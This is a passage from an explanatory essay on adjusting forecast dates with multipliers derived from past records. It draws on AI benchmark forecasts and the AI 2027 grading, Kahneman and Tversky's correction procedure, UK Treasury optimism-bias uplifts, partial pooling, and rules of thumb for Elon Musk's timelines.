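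Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The average individual in either group did no better than a simple rule of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend. People's accuracy on these short-term questions was unrelated to how likely they thought the long-term risks were, which is a reason not to use someone's record on next year's benchmark scores to correct their forecast for 2050.

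The tournament and the AI Digest survey suggest that the error in forecasts of AI benchmarks has changed over time. Forecasts from 2022 were much too low, while those from late 2024 were close. Different people made the later forecasts, which covered only a year, so it's impossible to say whether forecasters learned from their mistakes. But a large correction based on the 2022 results would have made the forecasts for 2025 too high.

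### Grading the *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how AI might develop over the following years. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding work in early 2027 and becomes far more capable than humans by the end of that year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario's first nine months with what had happened. Its main result was that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

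That figure averages pace ratios for very different things, including benchmark scores, computing power, revenue and company valuations, and it depends heavily on how they are combined. Averaging within each category first, and then across categories, gives 58% to 66%. Treating the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The AI Futures Project prefers the category averages because it thinks computing power would otherwise get too much weight for how little it reveals about AI's abilities.

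SWE-bench Verified is one of the slower items in the average. In the scenario, the best score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. The pace ratio is 0.19, which implies an R of 5.2 if progress continued at the same rate.

It sped up instead, and the score reached 80.9% by the end of December. If "mid-2025" means the end of August, about five months after publication, the average rate up to December implies an R of about 2.6. Four more months of data therefore halved the estimated error, so a pace ratio based on only a few months can easily be misleading.

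The second item is OpenAI's valuation, which was $300 billion when the scenario came out. It was forecast to reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later, but didn't reach it until October, about six months after the scenario came out. That gives an R of 3 and a pace ratio of 0.33. The same four-month delay on a forecast 21 months ahead would give an R of only 1.2.

Other items were on schedule or ahead. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. Progress on coding tasks was either close to the forecast or a third slower, depending on which version of the forecast the grader uses. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a person. This length grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' model that matched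 the scenario's dates, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in their originally published graph, which contained an error.

An outside reader's assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027*, is more generous. It concludes that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, about one month late. Progress predicted to take five months therefore took six, which gives an R of 1.2. But this assessment is somewhat lenient, since the SWE-bench score was still below 85% in December.

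### From a pace to a date

The simplest way to use the pace figure is to divide the time left in the scenario by it. April 2025 to January 2027 is 21 months. At 65% of the forecast pace, the same progress would take 21 / 0.65, or about 32 months, so events forecast for January 2027 would move to December 2027. The end of the scenario would move from December 2027 to mid-2029.

The choice of average has a large effect on the result.

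| Estimate of the pace | Multiplier | Date that replaces January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest category average (58%) | 1.72 | April 2028 |
| Headline figure (65%) | 1.54 | December 2027 |
| Mean of individual predictions (75%) | 1.33 | August 2027 |
| Median of individual predictions (84%) | 1.19 | May 2027 |

These dates span eleven months, although they all come from the same 15 predictions. They also assume a constant pace, but the AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. After allowing for this, it moved the scenario's final stage to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

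### The pace figure in August and November

By the summer of 2026, the scenario looked more accurate. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who wrote the February grading, added a note in July that progress was closer to 75% of the forecast pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at roughly 70 to 90%, depending on the choice of metrics and average. At that pace, an event forecast for January 2027 would happen between March and October 2027.

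This increase is hard to interpret because the list of predictions changed. The AI Futures Project dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also left out a prediction about the largest Chinese company's computing power, for lack of data, and began grading AI's effect on research speed separately for public and internal models. Removing the benchmark predictions would raise the average even if AI had not sped up, because they included the very slow SWE-bench result. There may be good reasons to drop old predictions when newer ones cover the same topics, but a grader would need to apply the same rules to both dates to measure the change in pace.

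The August review also found two clear misses about how people and governments would respond to AI. The largest error was about AI's prominence with the public, which showed no increase in the survey used for grading. The scenario also has China merging its AI projects and prioritizing computing power by mid-2026, but as far as the AI Futures Project knew, this had not happened.

Then, in November, one important measure moved ahead of the scenario. After an 11-week investigation of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI.

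In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the report to estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In the scenario, this happens five months later, around April 2027. The predicted lead was therefore about 24 months and the actual lead about 19, so R is 0.8. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this much acceleration by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

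The November result covers one company and one measure, so it doesn't replace the overall pace figure. But someone who multiplied all the scenario's dates by 1.54 in February would have expected this acceleration to take about 37 months instead of 24, and it seems to have taken 19.

However, measurements of real work suggest that the scenario's forecasts of task length were too early. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario and METR's benchmark greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can complete in practice. He cites OpenAI's internal data from June to October 2026, in which the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the scenario implied. Both findings could be right, because AI could be speeding up research through many short tasks while still struggling with long ones. If they are, some of the scenario's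 dates need a multiplier below 1 and others need one above 1.

### Can one multiplier cover all of AI?

Averaging R across questions can hide these differences. In the AI Digest survey, the geometric mean of R for the benchmarks and revenue is 0.82, which suggests moving forecasts earlier. Adding the one poll question, on public concern, raises the mean to 1.10, which suggests moving them later.

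That question is also a poor measure of public concern. Epoch AI's result of 0.625% is an average over several months, but Cotra gives the figure for December alone as 1%. Using the December figure raises the pace ratio from 0.15 to 0.38 and lowers R from 6.6 to 2.6. Even a perfect measure of public concern would be weak evidence of when AI will be able to do a particular task.

This record is too small to support separate multipliers for benchmarks, revenue and public response. The survey has only one question about revenue and one about public concern. If domain made no difference, a single-question category chosen in advance would still have a one in seven chance of containing the most extreme of the seven results. The *AI 2027* grading also suggests slow public response, but it relies on a survey covering much of the same period. *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast for OpenAI was nearly right,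 so it does not support treating the AI Digest group's large revenue error as a general pattern.

A forecast's error can be limited to one part of the calculation. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of Cotra's and Davidson's older AI forecasts. The forecasts were close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and according to the review, the actual figure was 200%, about four times the forecast pace on a log scale. The review traces Cotra's figure mainly to one paper about a single task. Replacing that estimate would be a better correction than multiplying every date in the forecast.

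The AI Futures Project's argument for using the overall pace starts from the scenario being detailed. If events follow a detailed forecast in roughly the right order but more slowly, it makes sense to keep the sequence and stretch the dates, whereas the dates are not worth correcting if the forecast is wrong in every respect. In the February grading, most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, such as the prediction that early AI agents would be impressive but unreliable.

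Kokotajlo also found it reassuring that three other methods gave similar answers in August. He and his colleagues had extrapolated METR's task lengths, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up coding to estimate when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The 75% pace implied mid-2027, and a 60% pace implied early 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters chose many of the inputs by judgment and acknowledged that they might have favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

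Some evidence suggests that the pace figure was useful, at least as a second opinion. In February, Kokotajlo's own median for full coding automation was 2029, more than a year later than the date from the 65% pace. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that he had moved it from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027. The February calculation was closer to this later view than his own February forecast was, but the later view could also be wrong, since the event has not yet happened.

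Kokotajlo gave the method very little weight in practice. In August, he moved his forecast one month earlier to account for the 75% pace, which is much more cautious than replacing a forecast with a multiplied date.

A stronger objection is that the pace is unlikely to stay constant. *AI 2027* describes AI speeding up its own development, so a small change in the growth rate now could shift later dates a lot. The blogger Zvi makes this point about forecasts of exponential growth in general in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thought the AI Futures Project was right to shorten its timelines after METR's report, but worried that some people were overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

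It's also unclear whose error the pace figure measures, because the scenario's dates were earlier than some of its authors' own forecasts. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 at the time, while a typical model run matching the scenario reached that milestone in March 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, a superhuman coder would arrive in about March 2028. That is a year later than in the scenario but about two years earlier than Lifland forecast, so applying the 1.54 multiplier to his forecast would move it in the wrong direction.

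Lifland's later adjustments show how hard it is to choose that direction. The model behind *AI 2027* had predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he chose 2030 to allow for factors the model might have missed. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the earlier model had. In August 2026, Lifland wrote that adding time had looked right, and he added a smaller allowance to his new forecast for the same reason. After METR's report in November, he moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers from about 2030 to 2027. If the new date is right, the allowance he added in August made that forecast less accurate.

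## How is a multiplier derived from a record, and does it improve forecasts?

The simplest multiplier is a forecaster's typical ratio of actual to predicted time. For the sixteen rocket and software forecasts in the earlier example, that ratio is 1.9, so a forecast of 12 months would become about 23. But part of any past error is luck, which won't recur. Kahneman and Tversky addressed this in 1977 with a five-step procedure for correcting intuitive predictions, which they republished as a paper in 1979.

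### Kahneman and Tversky's five steps

Their example is a publisher who has to predict how many copies a new book will sell.

1. Choose a reference class. The publisher picks other books of the same type.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class. These books sell 4,000 copies on average, and the publisher also needs to know how much their sales vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. The publisher likes the manuscript and expects 12,000.
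4. Judge how well such estimates predict outcomes, as a correlation. The publisher expects to pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling that share and subtracting 1 gives a rough correlation of 0.6.
5. Move the estimate towards the class average, keeping only that fraction of the distance between them. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

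If the publisher's impressions were worthless, the correlation would be 0 and the best forecast for every book would be 4,000. If they were perfect, the publisher could keep the 12,000. A record of past predictions is the best source for the correlation, because people relying on memory tend to recall the times a strong first impression proved right.

An expert might object that the corrected forecasts will almost never pick out a best-seller. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this, but replied that someone who keeps predicting exceptional sales will be right about a few books only by being wrong about many others.

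The procedure corrects forecasts that are too extreme, but it leaves much of the error when nearly all the forecasts are too early. Buehler and colleagues' thesis students predicted they would finish in 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, a difference of 21.6 days. With their correlation of .77, the fifth step gives 55.5 − 0.77 × 21.6, or 38.9 days. That is five days later than the students' own estimate and still more than two weeks too early.

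One solution is to predict the ratio of actual to forecast duration instead of the duration itself, just as Kahneman and Tversky preferred percentage overruns to costs. If similar projects take 1.6 times as long as forecast, the forecaster starts with a ratio of 1.6 for a new one and needs evidence about that project to change it.

### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg (2004) applied this idea in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, guidance for the UK Department for Transport. In his method, reference class forecasting, a planner collects past projects of the same type, calculates each one's overrun, and sorts the overruns from smallest to largest. If four-fifths of the projects overran by 50% or less, adding 50% to a new project's estimate leaves a one in five chance that it will finish later than the adjusted estimate, provided it resembles the old projects.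 The added percentage is called an uplift, so an uplift of 50% is a multiplier of 1.5.

*Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* describes adding a fixed contingency, often 10%, as the more traditional approach. With a record like the sixteen forecasts, adding 10% would make little difference, since about 21% of events would happen by the original date and 24% by the extended one.

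### Median, mean or 80th percentile?

The sixteen forecasts have an average log ratio of 0.65. If their log ratios follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, the record supports several multipliers.

| Figure | Calculation | Multiplier | A 12-month forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | e^0.65 | 1.9 | 23 months |
| Mean | e^(0.65 + 0.8²/2) | 2.6 | 32 months |
| 80th percentile | e^(0.65 + 0.84 × 0.8) | 3.8 | 45 months |

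No multiplier suits every forecast, since about one event in five happens on or before its original forecast date. Multiplying the forecasts by 1.9 brings about two-thirds of them closer to the truth on the log scale and moves the other third further away.

The median suits someone who wants a date that is as likely to be too early as too late. The mean is better for a budget that covers many such projects, because together they will take about 2.6 times as many months as planned. The 80th percentile suits a promise that would be expensive to break, such as the opening date of a hotel that is already taking bookings.

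The right percentile depends on how bad it is to finish late compared with finishing early. Suppose a month of lateness is four times as bad as a month of waiting with everything ready. The best date to plan for is then the 80th percentile, because 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If the two are equally bad, the best date is the median.

A large organisation can hold a shared reserve instead of adding a safe margin to every project. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK finance ministry's rules for appraising public spending, departments calculate a contingency for each project but typically don't give it to the project, because the government insures itself. The same reasoning applies to time as well as money. Across many projects, some early finishes offset the late ones, so a shared reserve based on the mean is smaller than the total reserve needed to plan each project at its 80th percentile.

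People are poor at choosing a high percentile by intuition. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people give a range they are 98% sure of, the true value typically falls outside it more than 25% of the time. Similarly, fewer than half of the thesis students met their own pessimistic dates. Taking the 80th percentile from a record is therefore safer than asking the forecaster for a safe date.

As in Jørgensen's example, a forecaster who correctly names the most likely date will still tend to name one that is too early. The most likely ratio in this distribution is e^(0.65 − 0.8²), or 1.01, so such a forecaster would produce almost exactly this record. HM Treasury defines a central estimate as the most likely value, so a planner who follows that definition may need an uplift to reach the median or mean, even if they judged the project perfectly.

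### Partial pooling

On their own, the eight rocket forecasts have a typical ratio of 2.5 and the eight software forecasts 1.5. Using these as separate multipliers assumes that the whole gap is real, while using 1.9 for both assumes that it is all luck. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. It moves each domain's average log ratio towards the overall average, keeping a fraction *w* of the distance:

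*w* = *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²/*n*)

*t* is the standard deviation of the domains' true averages, *s* is the standard deviation of the errors within a domain, and *n* is the number of forecasts in the domain. *s*²/*n* measures how much a domain's average varies by chance. With *t* = 0.3, *s* = 0.8 and *n* = 8, the weight is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.08), or 0.53. The rocket average moves from 0.9 to 0.65 + 0.53 × 0.25 = 0.78, which gives a multiplier of 2.2. The software average moves from 0.4 to 0.52, for a multiplier of 1.7.

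With the same two averages, the multipliers depend on how many forecasts each domain has.

| Forecasts per domain | Weight | Rocket multiplier | Software multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 0.85 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 0.97 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

This adjustment accounts for regression to the mean. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of firms that did exceptionally well last year and will probably do a little worse this year. Some of those firms were good and some were lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over. Similarly, the domain where events ran furthest behind the forecasts probably had some bad luck, so its next events will tend to be less late.

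Partial pooling is closely related to the fifth step of their procedure, because in both the forecaster keeps the part of a difference that is likely to recur. The weight *w* equals the expected correlation between the domains' averages in one batch of *n* forecasts and their averages in the next.

The value of *t* is hard to estimate because two domains provide very little evidence of how much domains differ in general. If we subtract the part of this record's observed gap that luck would produce on average, the rest implies a *t* of about 0.21, which would lower the weight to 0.36 and give multipliers of 2.1 and 1.8. Records of other forecasters or projects can help. For the ten project types in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's table, the logarithms of the average ratios have a standard deviation of only about 0.15. Using that value for *t* lowers the weight to 0.22 and gives multipliers of 2.0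 and 1.8, hardly different from using 1.9 for both.

### The UK Treasury's uplifts

The UK government has had separate corrections for different types of project since 2003. They come from the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002), which covers 50 public projects from the previous 20 years, each costing more than £40 million. The review defines optimism bias as the actual value minus the estimate, divided by the estimate. For time, this is the timeline accuracy ratio minus 1. For conventionally procured projects, the average optimism bias was 17% for the duration of the works and 47% for capital cost.

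HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* turns the results into a range of uplifts for each type of project.

| Project type | Upper uplift for works duration | Upper uplift for capital cost | Lower uplift for works duration | Lower uplift for capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and development, including software | 54% | 200% | 10% | 10% |
| Buildings, non-standard | 39% | 51% | 2% | 4% |
| Civil engineering, non-standard | 25% | 66% | 3% | 6% |
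| Civil engineering, standard | 20% | 44% | 1% | 3% |
| Buildings, standard | 4% | 24% | 1% | 2% |

The upper figures are average overruns, not worst cases, measured when a project had an outline business case. HM Treasury warns that earlier estimates may need larger uplifts. The lower figures are targets for managers to reach by the time they sign the contract. Time and cost need separate uplifts because applying the cost figure to a software project's schedule would triple it, while the time figure would add about half.

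Works duration starts when the contract is awarded, so these percentages don't cover the time before that. Suppose a specialist hospital is due to open in 48 months, with 20 months until the contract award and 28 months of work. The 39% uplift extends the work to 38.9 months and the total to 58.9, so the multiplier for the opening date is 1.23. Any delay in awarding the contract would need its own correction.

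The correction also depends on the project type. HM Treasury classes general hospitals as standard buildings and specialist hospitals as non-standard. An estimate of 28 months becomes 29 months for a standard building and 39 for a non-standard one. A building is non-standard if it is innovative, mostly unique or very complex, and planners could easily disagree about how to classify a large general hospital with a specialist wing. If the standard and non-standard parts are both substantial and can't be separated, HM Treasury averages the two uplifts, weighted by the size of each part.

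Some of the differences between types could also be luck. Spreading 50 projects evenly over the six types in the guidance would give only about eight of each. If we pooled the uplifts using *t* = 0.15 and a standard deviation within each type of 0.47, the uplift for equipment and development would fall from 54% to about 32%, and the uplift for standard buildings would rise from 4% to about 11%. The value of 0.47 is implied by the gap between the mean and median delays of the dams discussed earlier.

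### Reducing an uplift

Planners start with the upper figure and reduce it as they deal with the causes of past delays. HM Treasury lists how much each cause contributed to the delays in each type of project. For non-standard buildings, for example, an inadequate business case accounts for 22% of the average delay and poor contractors for 5%. Planners score each cause from 0 (not dealt with) to 1 (fully dealt with).

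In HM Treasury's example, the planners of a 28-month building project fully deal with four causes, which account for 5%, 2%, 5% and 3% of the delay. They score themselves 0.4 on a fifth, the business case, which accounts for 22%. This reduces the uplift by 5 + 2 + 5 + 3 + (22 × 0.4) = 23.8%, from 39% to 29.7%, and the corrected duration falls from 38.9 months to 36.3. With the lower uplift of 2%, the duration would be 28.6 months.

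This reintroduces the planner's judgment, which the uplift was supposed to correct. HM Treasury therefore requires clear evidence that the planners have dealt with each cause, and recommends independent verification. But some causes are outside the planners' control. In non-standard civil engineering, political and economic causes, such as opposition from a major party or a stock market crash, account for 43% of the average delay. Even if planners removed every other cause, the uplift would fall only from 25% to about 11%, well above the lower figure of 3%.

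The reductions may also be too large, because past managers dealt with risks too and the average overrun is what remained after their efforts. A reduction is justified only if risk management is better than it was on past projects. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a £100 million project starts with an uplift of £66 million. The planners then spend £10 million to prevent a risk that would have cost £30 million, and reduce the uplift to £36 million. If similar earlier projects had prevented similar risks and still overrun by 66% on average, the new project should keep the full uplift.

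The Green Book, as updated in February 2026, still requires planners to increase their estimates of cost and time from the start of an appraisal. The size of the increase should come from the average errors in the organisation's own past forecasts or in similar projects elsewhere. Organisations without such a record use the generic percentages in HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013), which still appear in the worked examples from June 2026. A department with no data of its own may therefore be correcting its schedules with the results of projects from the 1980s and 1990s, although Mott MacDonald had already seen overruns shrinking in the later years of its study.

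### Do corrected forecasts do better?

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared reference class forecasting with the most common traditional methods, using data from real projects. The traditional methods included Monte Carlo simulation, which simulates a project plan many times with random delays, and earned value management, which extrapolates from the work finished so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time.

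A multiplier's accuracy should depend on how similar the past projects are to the new one. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, interviewed 76 project managers about what makes projects similar and identified six key properties. They then tested the method on 52 projects using cross-validation, which means repeatedly setting aside part of a record, calculating the correction from the rest, and checking it on the part set aside. Fifty-two projects are too few to divide into very narrow classes, because even two possible values for each of the six properties would give 64 combinations.

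Uplifts also seem to have worked fairly well for British rail costs. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that estimates with uplifts and contingencies rose by an average of only 7% as projects moved through planning and construction. This suggests the corrections removed most of the average error, but it doesn't show how far individual projects missed, or whether the schedules were equally accurate. The analysis left out the rail programme that began in 2014, which the government had reviewed because of rising costs and delays.

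The rail research measured optimism bias against estimates without contingency, so an uplift of 20% doesn't mean that the estimates including contingency were 20% too low. Similarly, if events used to take 1.5 times as long as a forecaster predicted, and the forecaster now adds 50% to each predicted duration, applying a 1.5 multiplier would count the same delay twice.

The Treasury's lower figures conflict with evidence on later stages of planning. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* reports that cost and schedule estimates are optimistic at every stage, and that the main change as a project progresses is a smaller risk of an extreme overrun. If so, planners should lower the 80th or 90th percentile more than the median as they approach the contract.

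A correction can also change the outcome. A team that learns its 12-month project now has 23 months may take longer as a result, which would make the multiplier look more accurate than it was. This is less of a problem when the forecaster can't influence the event.

### When a domain multiplier is worth using

A domain multiplier is worth using if it makes forecasts more accurate than both no correction and a single multiplier for every domain. This comparison must use forecasts that weren't used to calculate the multiplier. Forecasters A and B from the first section show why. The table gives their average squared log ratio after each correction, so lower is better.

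| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Multiplier from all four events, tested on the same four | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Multiplier from three events, tested on the fourth, for each event in turn | 0.00 | 0.71 |

A was consistently late, so the correction works on new events as well as old ones. B was not consistently late, and B's multiplier makes forecasts of new events much worse, even though it seems to help slightly on the events it was derived from.

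We can also calculate how much domain multipliers should help on average. Suppose a forecaster's log ratios average 0.65 overall, the true domain averages have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the errors within each domain have a standard deviation of 0.8. The record has eight forecasts in each of two domains.

| Correction | Expected squared log error of the next forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 1.15 |
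| One multiplier for both domains | 0.73 |
| A separate multiplier for each domain | 0.72 |
| Partially pooled multipliers | 0.70 |

The single multiplier gives nearly all of the improvement that separate multipliers would, even though the domains in this example really differ. Most of the remaining error is scatter, which contributes 0.64 whichever correction is used.

In this model, separate multipliers beat a common one only if each domain has more than (*s*/*t*)² forecasts. Here that is 0.64 / 0.09, or about 7, so each domain needs at least eight forecasts. If the domains differ by only 0.15, as the project types do, each needs at least 29. Partial pooling does at least as well as separate or common multipliers if *t* and *s* are right, but a bad guess at *t* can cancel the advantage.

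A test with 80% power would need more than 1,000 new forecasts to confirm such a small improvement over 1.9, if the pooled multipliers of 2.2 and 1.7 were exactly right. With the same power, showing that 1.9 beats no correction would take about 50 new forecasts, if 1.9 were exactly right for both domains.

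## What goes wrong when a multiplier has no base rate behind it?

People who want to correct a forecast often have no record to calculate from, so they use a rule of thumb. The best known is Hofstadter's law, from Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which states that a task always takes longer than you expect, even if you allow for the law. Hofstadter was discussing computer chess, where a machine champion had seemed about ten years away for decades. Taken literally, the law rules out every multiplier, because the corrected date would still be too early. The law eventually failed on computer chess, since McDermott's forecast of 1996 turned out to be too cautious.

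A more specific rule among programmers is to double the estimate and move to the next larger unit of time. Suppin (2003), in *A Practical Vision for Software Management*, calls this Westheimer's Rule and gives the example of allowing two days for a one-hour task. Poul-Henning Kamp, writing in Communications of the ACM, works out the multipliers it implies: 48 for a one-hour task, 14 for one day, 8 for one week and 24 for one month. The result also depends on the unit used for the estimate. A project of "52 weeks" becomes 104 months, almost nine years, but the same project estimated at "12 months" becomes 24 years.

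Other rules apply to one person, such as those for "Elon time", which is what investors and journalists half-jokingly call the gap between Elon Musk's dates and reality. They disagree about its size. In 2018 the analyst Gene Munster's rule was to add three to nine months, according to CleanTechnica's *Gene Munster* (2018). CleanTechnica's *Tesla [TSLA] FUD* (2019) suggests that the term may once have meant adding 50%. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson says he is "always wrong by two or three times" in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Goal Timelines Tend To Miss The Mark*. A parody website described in Fox Business' *Twitter, Tesla, Neuralink, SpaceX* might turn six months into two years.

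The choice of multiplier matters a lot for long forecasts. Suppose someone predicts in December 2026 that an event is three years away. A multiplier of 1.3 moves the date from the end of 2029 to late 2030, a multiplier of 2 to the end of 2032, and a multiplier of 3 to the end of 2035. The rules for Musk give an even wider range.

| Rule | Multiplier for a three-year forecast | New date |
|---|---|---|
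| Munster: add 3 to 9 months | 1.08 to 1.25 | March to September 2030 |
| Add 50% | 1.5 | June 2031 |
| Isaacson: two or three times | 2 to 3 | December 2032 to December 2035 |
| Parody website: six months means two years | 4 | December 2038 |

Munster was discussing Tesla's production targets, which were often only months away. For a six-month target, his rule gives a multiplier of 1.5 to 2.5, so his rule is much closer to Isaacson's than it appears in the table.

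A multiplier also magnifies any vagueness in the original forecast. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Musk predicted that space would be the most economical place to put AI in 36 months, "but probably closer to 30 months". Tripling both figures turns the six-month gap between them into 18 months.

### A few memorable misses

Isaacson's range is about what someone would get by remembering Musk's most famous delays. SpaceX planned to launch its first rocket, the Falcon 1, in November 2003, 15 months after the company began, but launched it in March 2006, according to Hackaday's *Working For Elon Musk* (2016). If the plan dates from the company's first month, the ratio of actual to predicted time is 2.9. Tesla planned to deliver its electric lorry, the Semi, two years after unveiling it but took about five, a ratio of 2.5. The Cybertruck's ratio was 1.9, and the geometric mean of the three ratios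 is 2.4.

But the eight finished factory and car events in Musk's record, including the Cybertruck, had a geometric mean ratio of 0.96. Some, such as the start of Model Y production, came early, and people are less likely to remember those. Even if the three delays were a fair sample, they would be too few to estimate the typical ratio well. With the same scatter as in the rocket and software example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 to 6.

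Isaacson also mentioned Mars. Musk has given several dates for reaching it. In 2011 he put it 10 to 20 years away, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s Missed Goal Habit Is Only Getting Worse*. That forecast doesn't run out until 2031.

A biographer has probably heard many deadlines that never became public, so Isaacson's impression may rest on more than these examples. Even a few remembered misses are some evidence. But someone who can list a forecaster's misses can usually find the other forecasts too, and should look for them before choosing a multiplier.

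### Correcting only the forecasts that seem doubtful

Suppose Musk says home robots and a flight to Mars are each three years away. Two investors think his dates need doubling, but they apply the rule only to claims they find implausible. One doubts the robots, and so expects them in six years and the Mars flight in three. The other doubts the Mars flight and expects the reverse. Both believe they have corrected for Musk's optimism, but their forecasts differ only because of their opinions about robots and Mars.

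People can also apply a multiplier to only one side of a debate. A reader who doubles every timeline from AI companies but accepts a sceptic's "not before 2040" unchanged will end up with late dates, whichever side has the better record.

Discounting some forecasts more than others can be reasonable. Musk's dates for self-driving have been much worse than his dates for factories, so a single discount would fit neither. But anyone with a reason for the difference can state it as a rule, such as "double the forecast time for products nobody has built yet". They then have to apply the rule to products they are excited about too.

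### Correcting twice

At Tesla's annual meeting in June 2018, a shareholder asked Musk whether to keep discounting his dates or whether he had learned anything. Wieczner (2018) reports in *Elon Musk Admits Mistakes Caused Tesla's Model 3 Production Delays* that Musk said he was trying to recalibrate his estimates. If Musk now turned a 12-month estimate into 18 months before announcing it, a shareholder who still added 50% would expect 27 months. But if Musk hadn't changed, a shareholder who stopped adding time would make the old error again.

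Kamp's column gives a more extreme example as a joke. He starts with a program that takes one month to write. Following Frederick Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, he triples the time to make it a product that strangers can use, and triples it again to make it a library for other programmers. He then triples it twice more, for meeting an industry standard and for working in other languages, which makes 81 months. Finally, he applies the doubling rule to the 80 months that remain and gets 160 years, although the four triplings had already allowed for the extra work. The doubling rule gives two years when applied to the original month.

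A forecaster's promise to do better isn't enough reason to stop correcting, since Kahneman and Tversky found that planners who add an allowance rarely add enough. Comparing forecasts from before and after the change would show whether they improved. For Musk, the 2018 meeting would be a useful starting point, because Fortune counted at least 30 predictions about the timing of Tesla products. Until then, a shareholder who thinks there is an even chance that Musk has fixed the problem could use a multiplier of about 1.2, which is halfway between 1 and 1.5 on the log scale.

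### Forecasters who expect a discount

Musk also told the meeting that when he was a child, his brother Kimbal used to lie to him about when the school bus left. Musk would turn up slightly after the false time and still catch the bus. The trick worked only because Musk believed Kimbal. If he had learned to add ten minutes to whatever Kimbal told him, Kimbal would have had to name an even earlier time.

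The same can happen in business. Munster argues that Musk gives suppliers, employees, customers and investors the same ambitious date because anyone who sees slack in the schedule will slow down. Suppose a manager needs parts in 12 months, and suppliers take 1.5 times as long as she asks. She announces a deadline of 8 months, and an investor who multiplies it by 1.5 gets the right date. Once the suppliers notice, they add 50% to her deadline before planning their work, and still take 1.5 times as long as they plan. She now has to announce 5.3 months to get the parts in 12 (5.3 × 1.5 × 1.5). An investor who still multiplies by 1.5 will expect them in 8 months, four months too early, because the right multiplier is now 2.25.

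Estimates can move the other way too. Programmers who expect a manager to halve their estimates may double them first, which hurts any colleague who gives an honest figure.

The law may do little to discourage early dates. Fox Business reports that a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit over Musk's forecasts of Model 3 production, noting that he had qualified them and that securities law doesn't punish companies for missing targets.

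None of this matters if the forecaster doesn't know about the discount or doesn't care how people react. A private discount is therefore safer than a published one, such as the UK Treasury's uplifts, which project sponsors can anticipate. Recalculating a published correction from recent forecasts would at least show whether people had started announcing earlier dates.

### When the record comes from another period

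CleanTechnica's 2019 article argued that investors no longer needed to add 50% to Musk's timelines, because experience had made them "extremely realistic". People plausibly get better at estimating work they have done before, but the article was discussing self-driving software, which Tesla had not finished before. The following month, Musk said the software would be "feature-complete" in a couple of months. If that means driving without supervision, this is the forecast whose ratio is already at least 38.

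Keeping an old multiplier for too long can be just as harmful. Suppose events in a field take twice as long as forecast because progress is half as fast as the forecasters assume. If progress then doubles in speed and the forecasters don't change their assumptions, their new forecasts will be right. Applying the old multiplier of 2 would then make the predicted wait twice as long as the real one.

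Almost any forecaster with a bad record can claim that things are different now, so the claim needs its own evidence. One approach is to treat the earlier and later periods as two domains and use partial pooling, which keeps only part of the apparent change when the later record is short.

### Later or never

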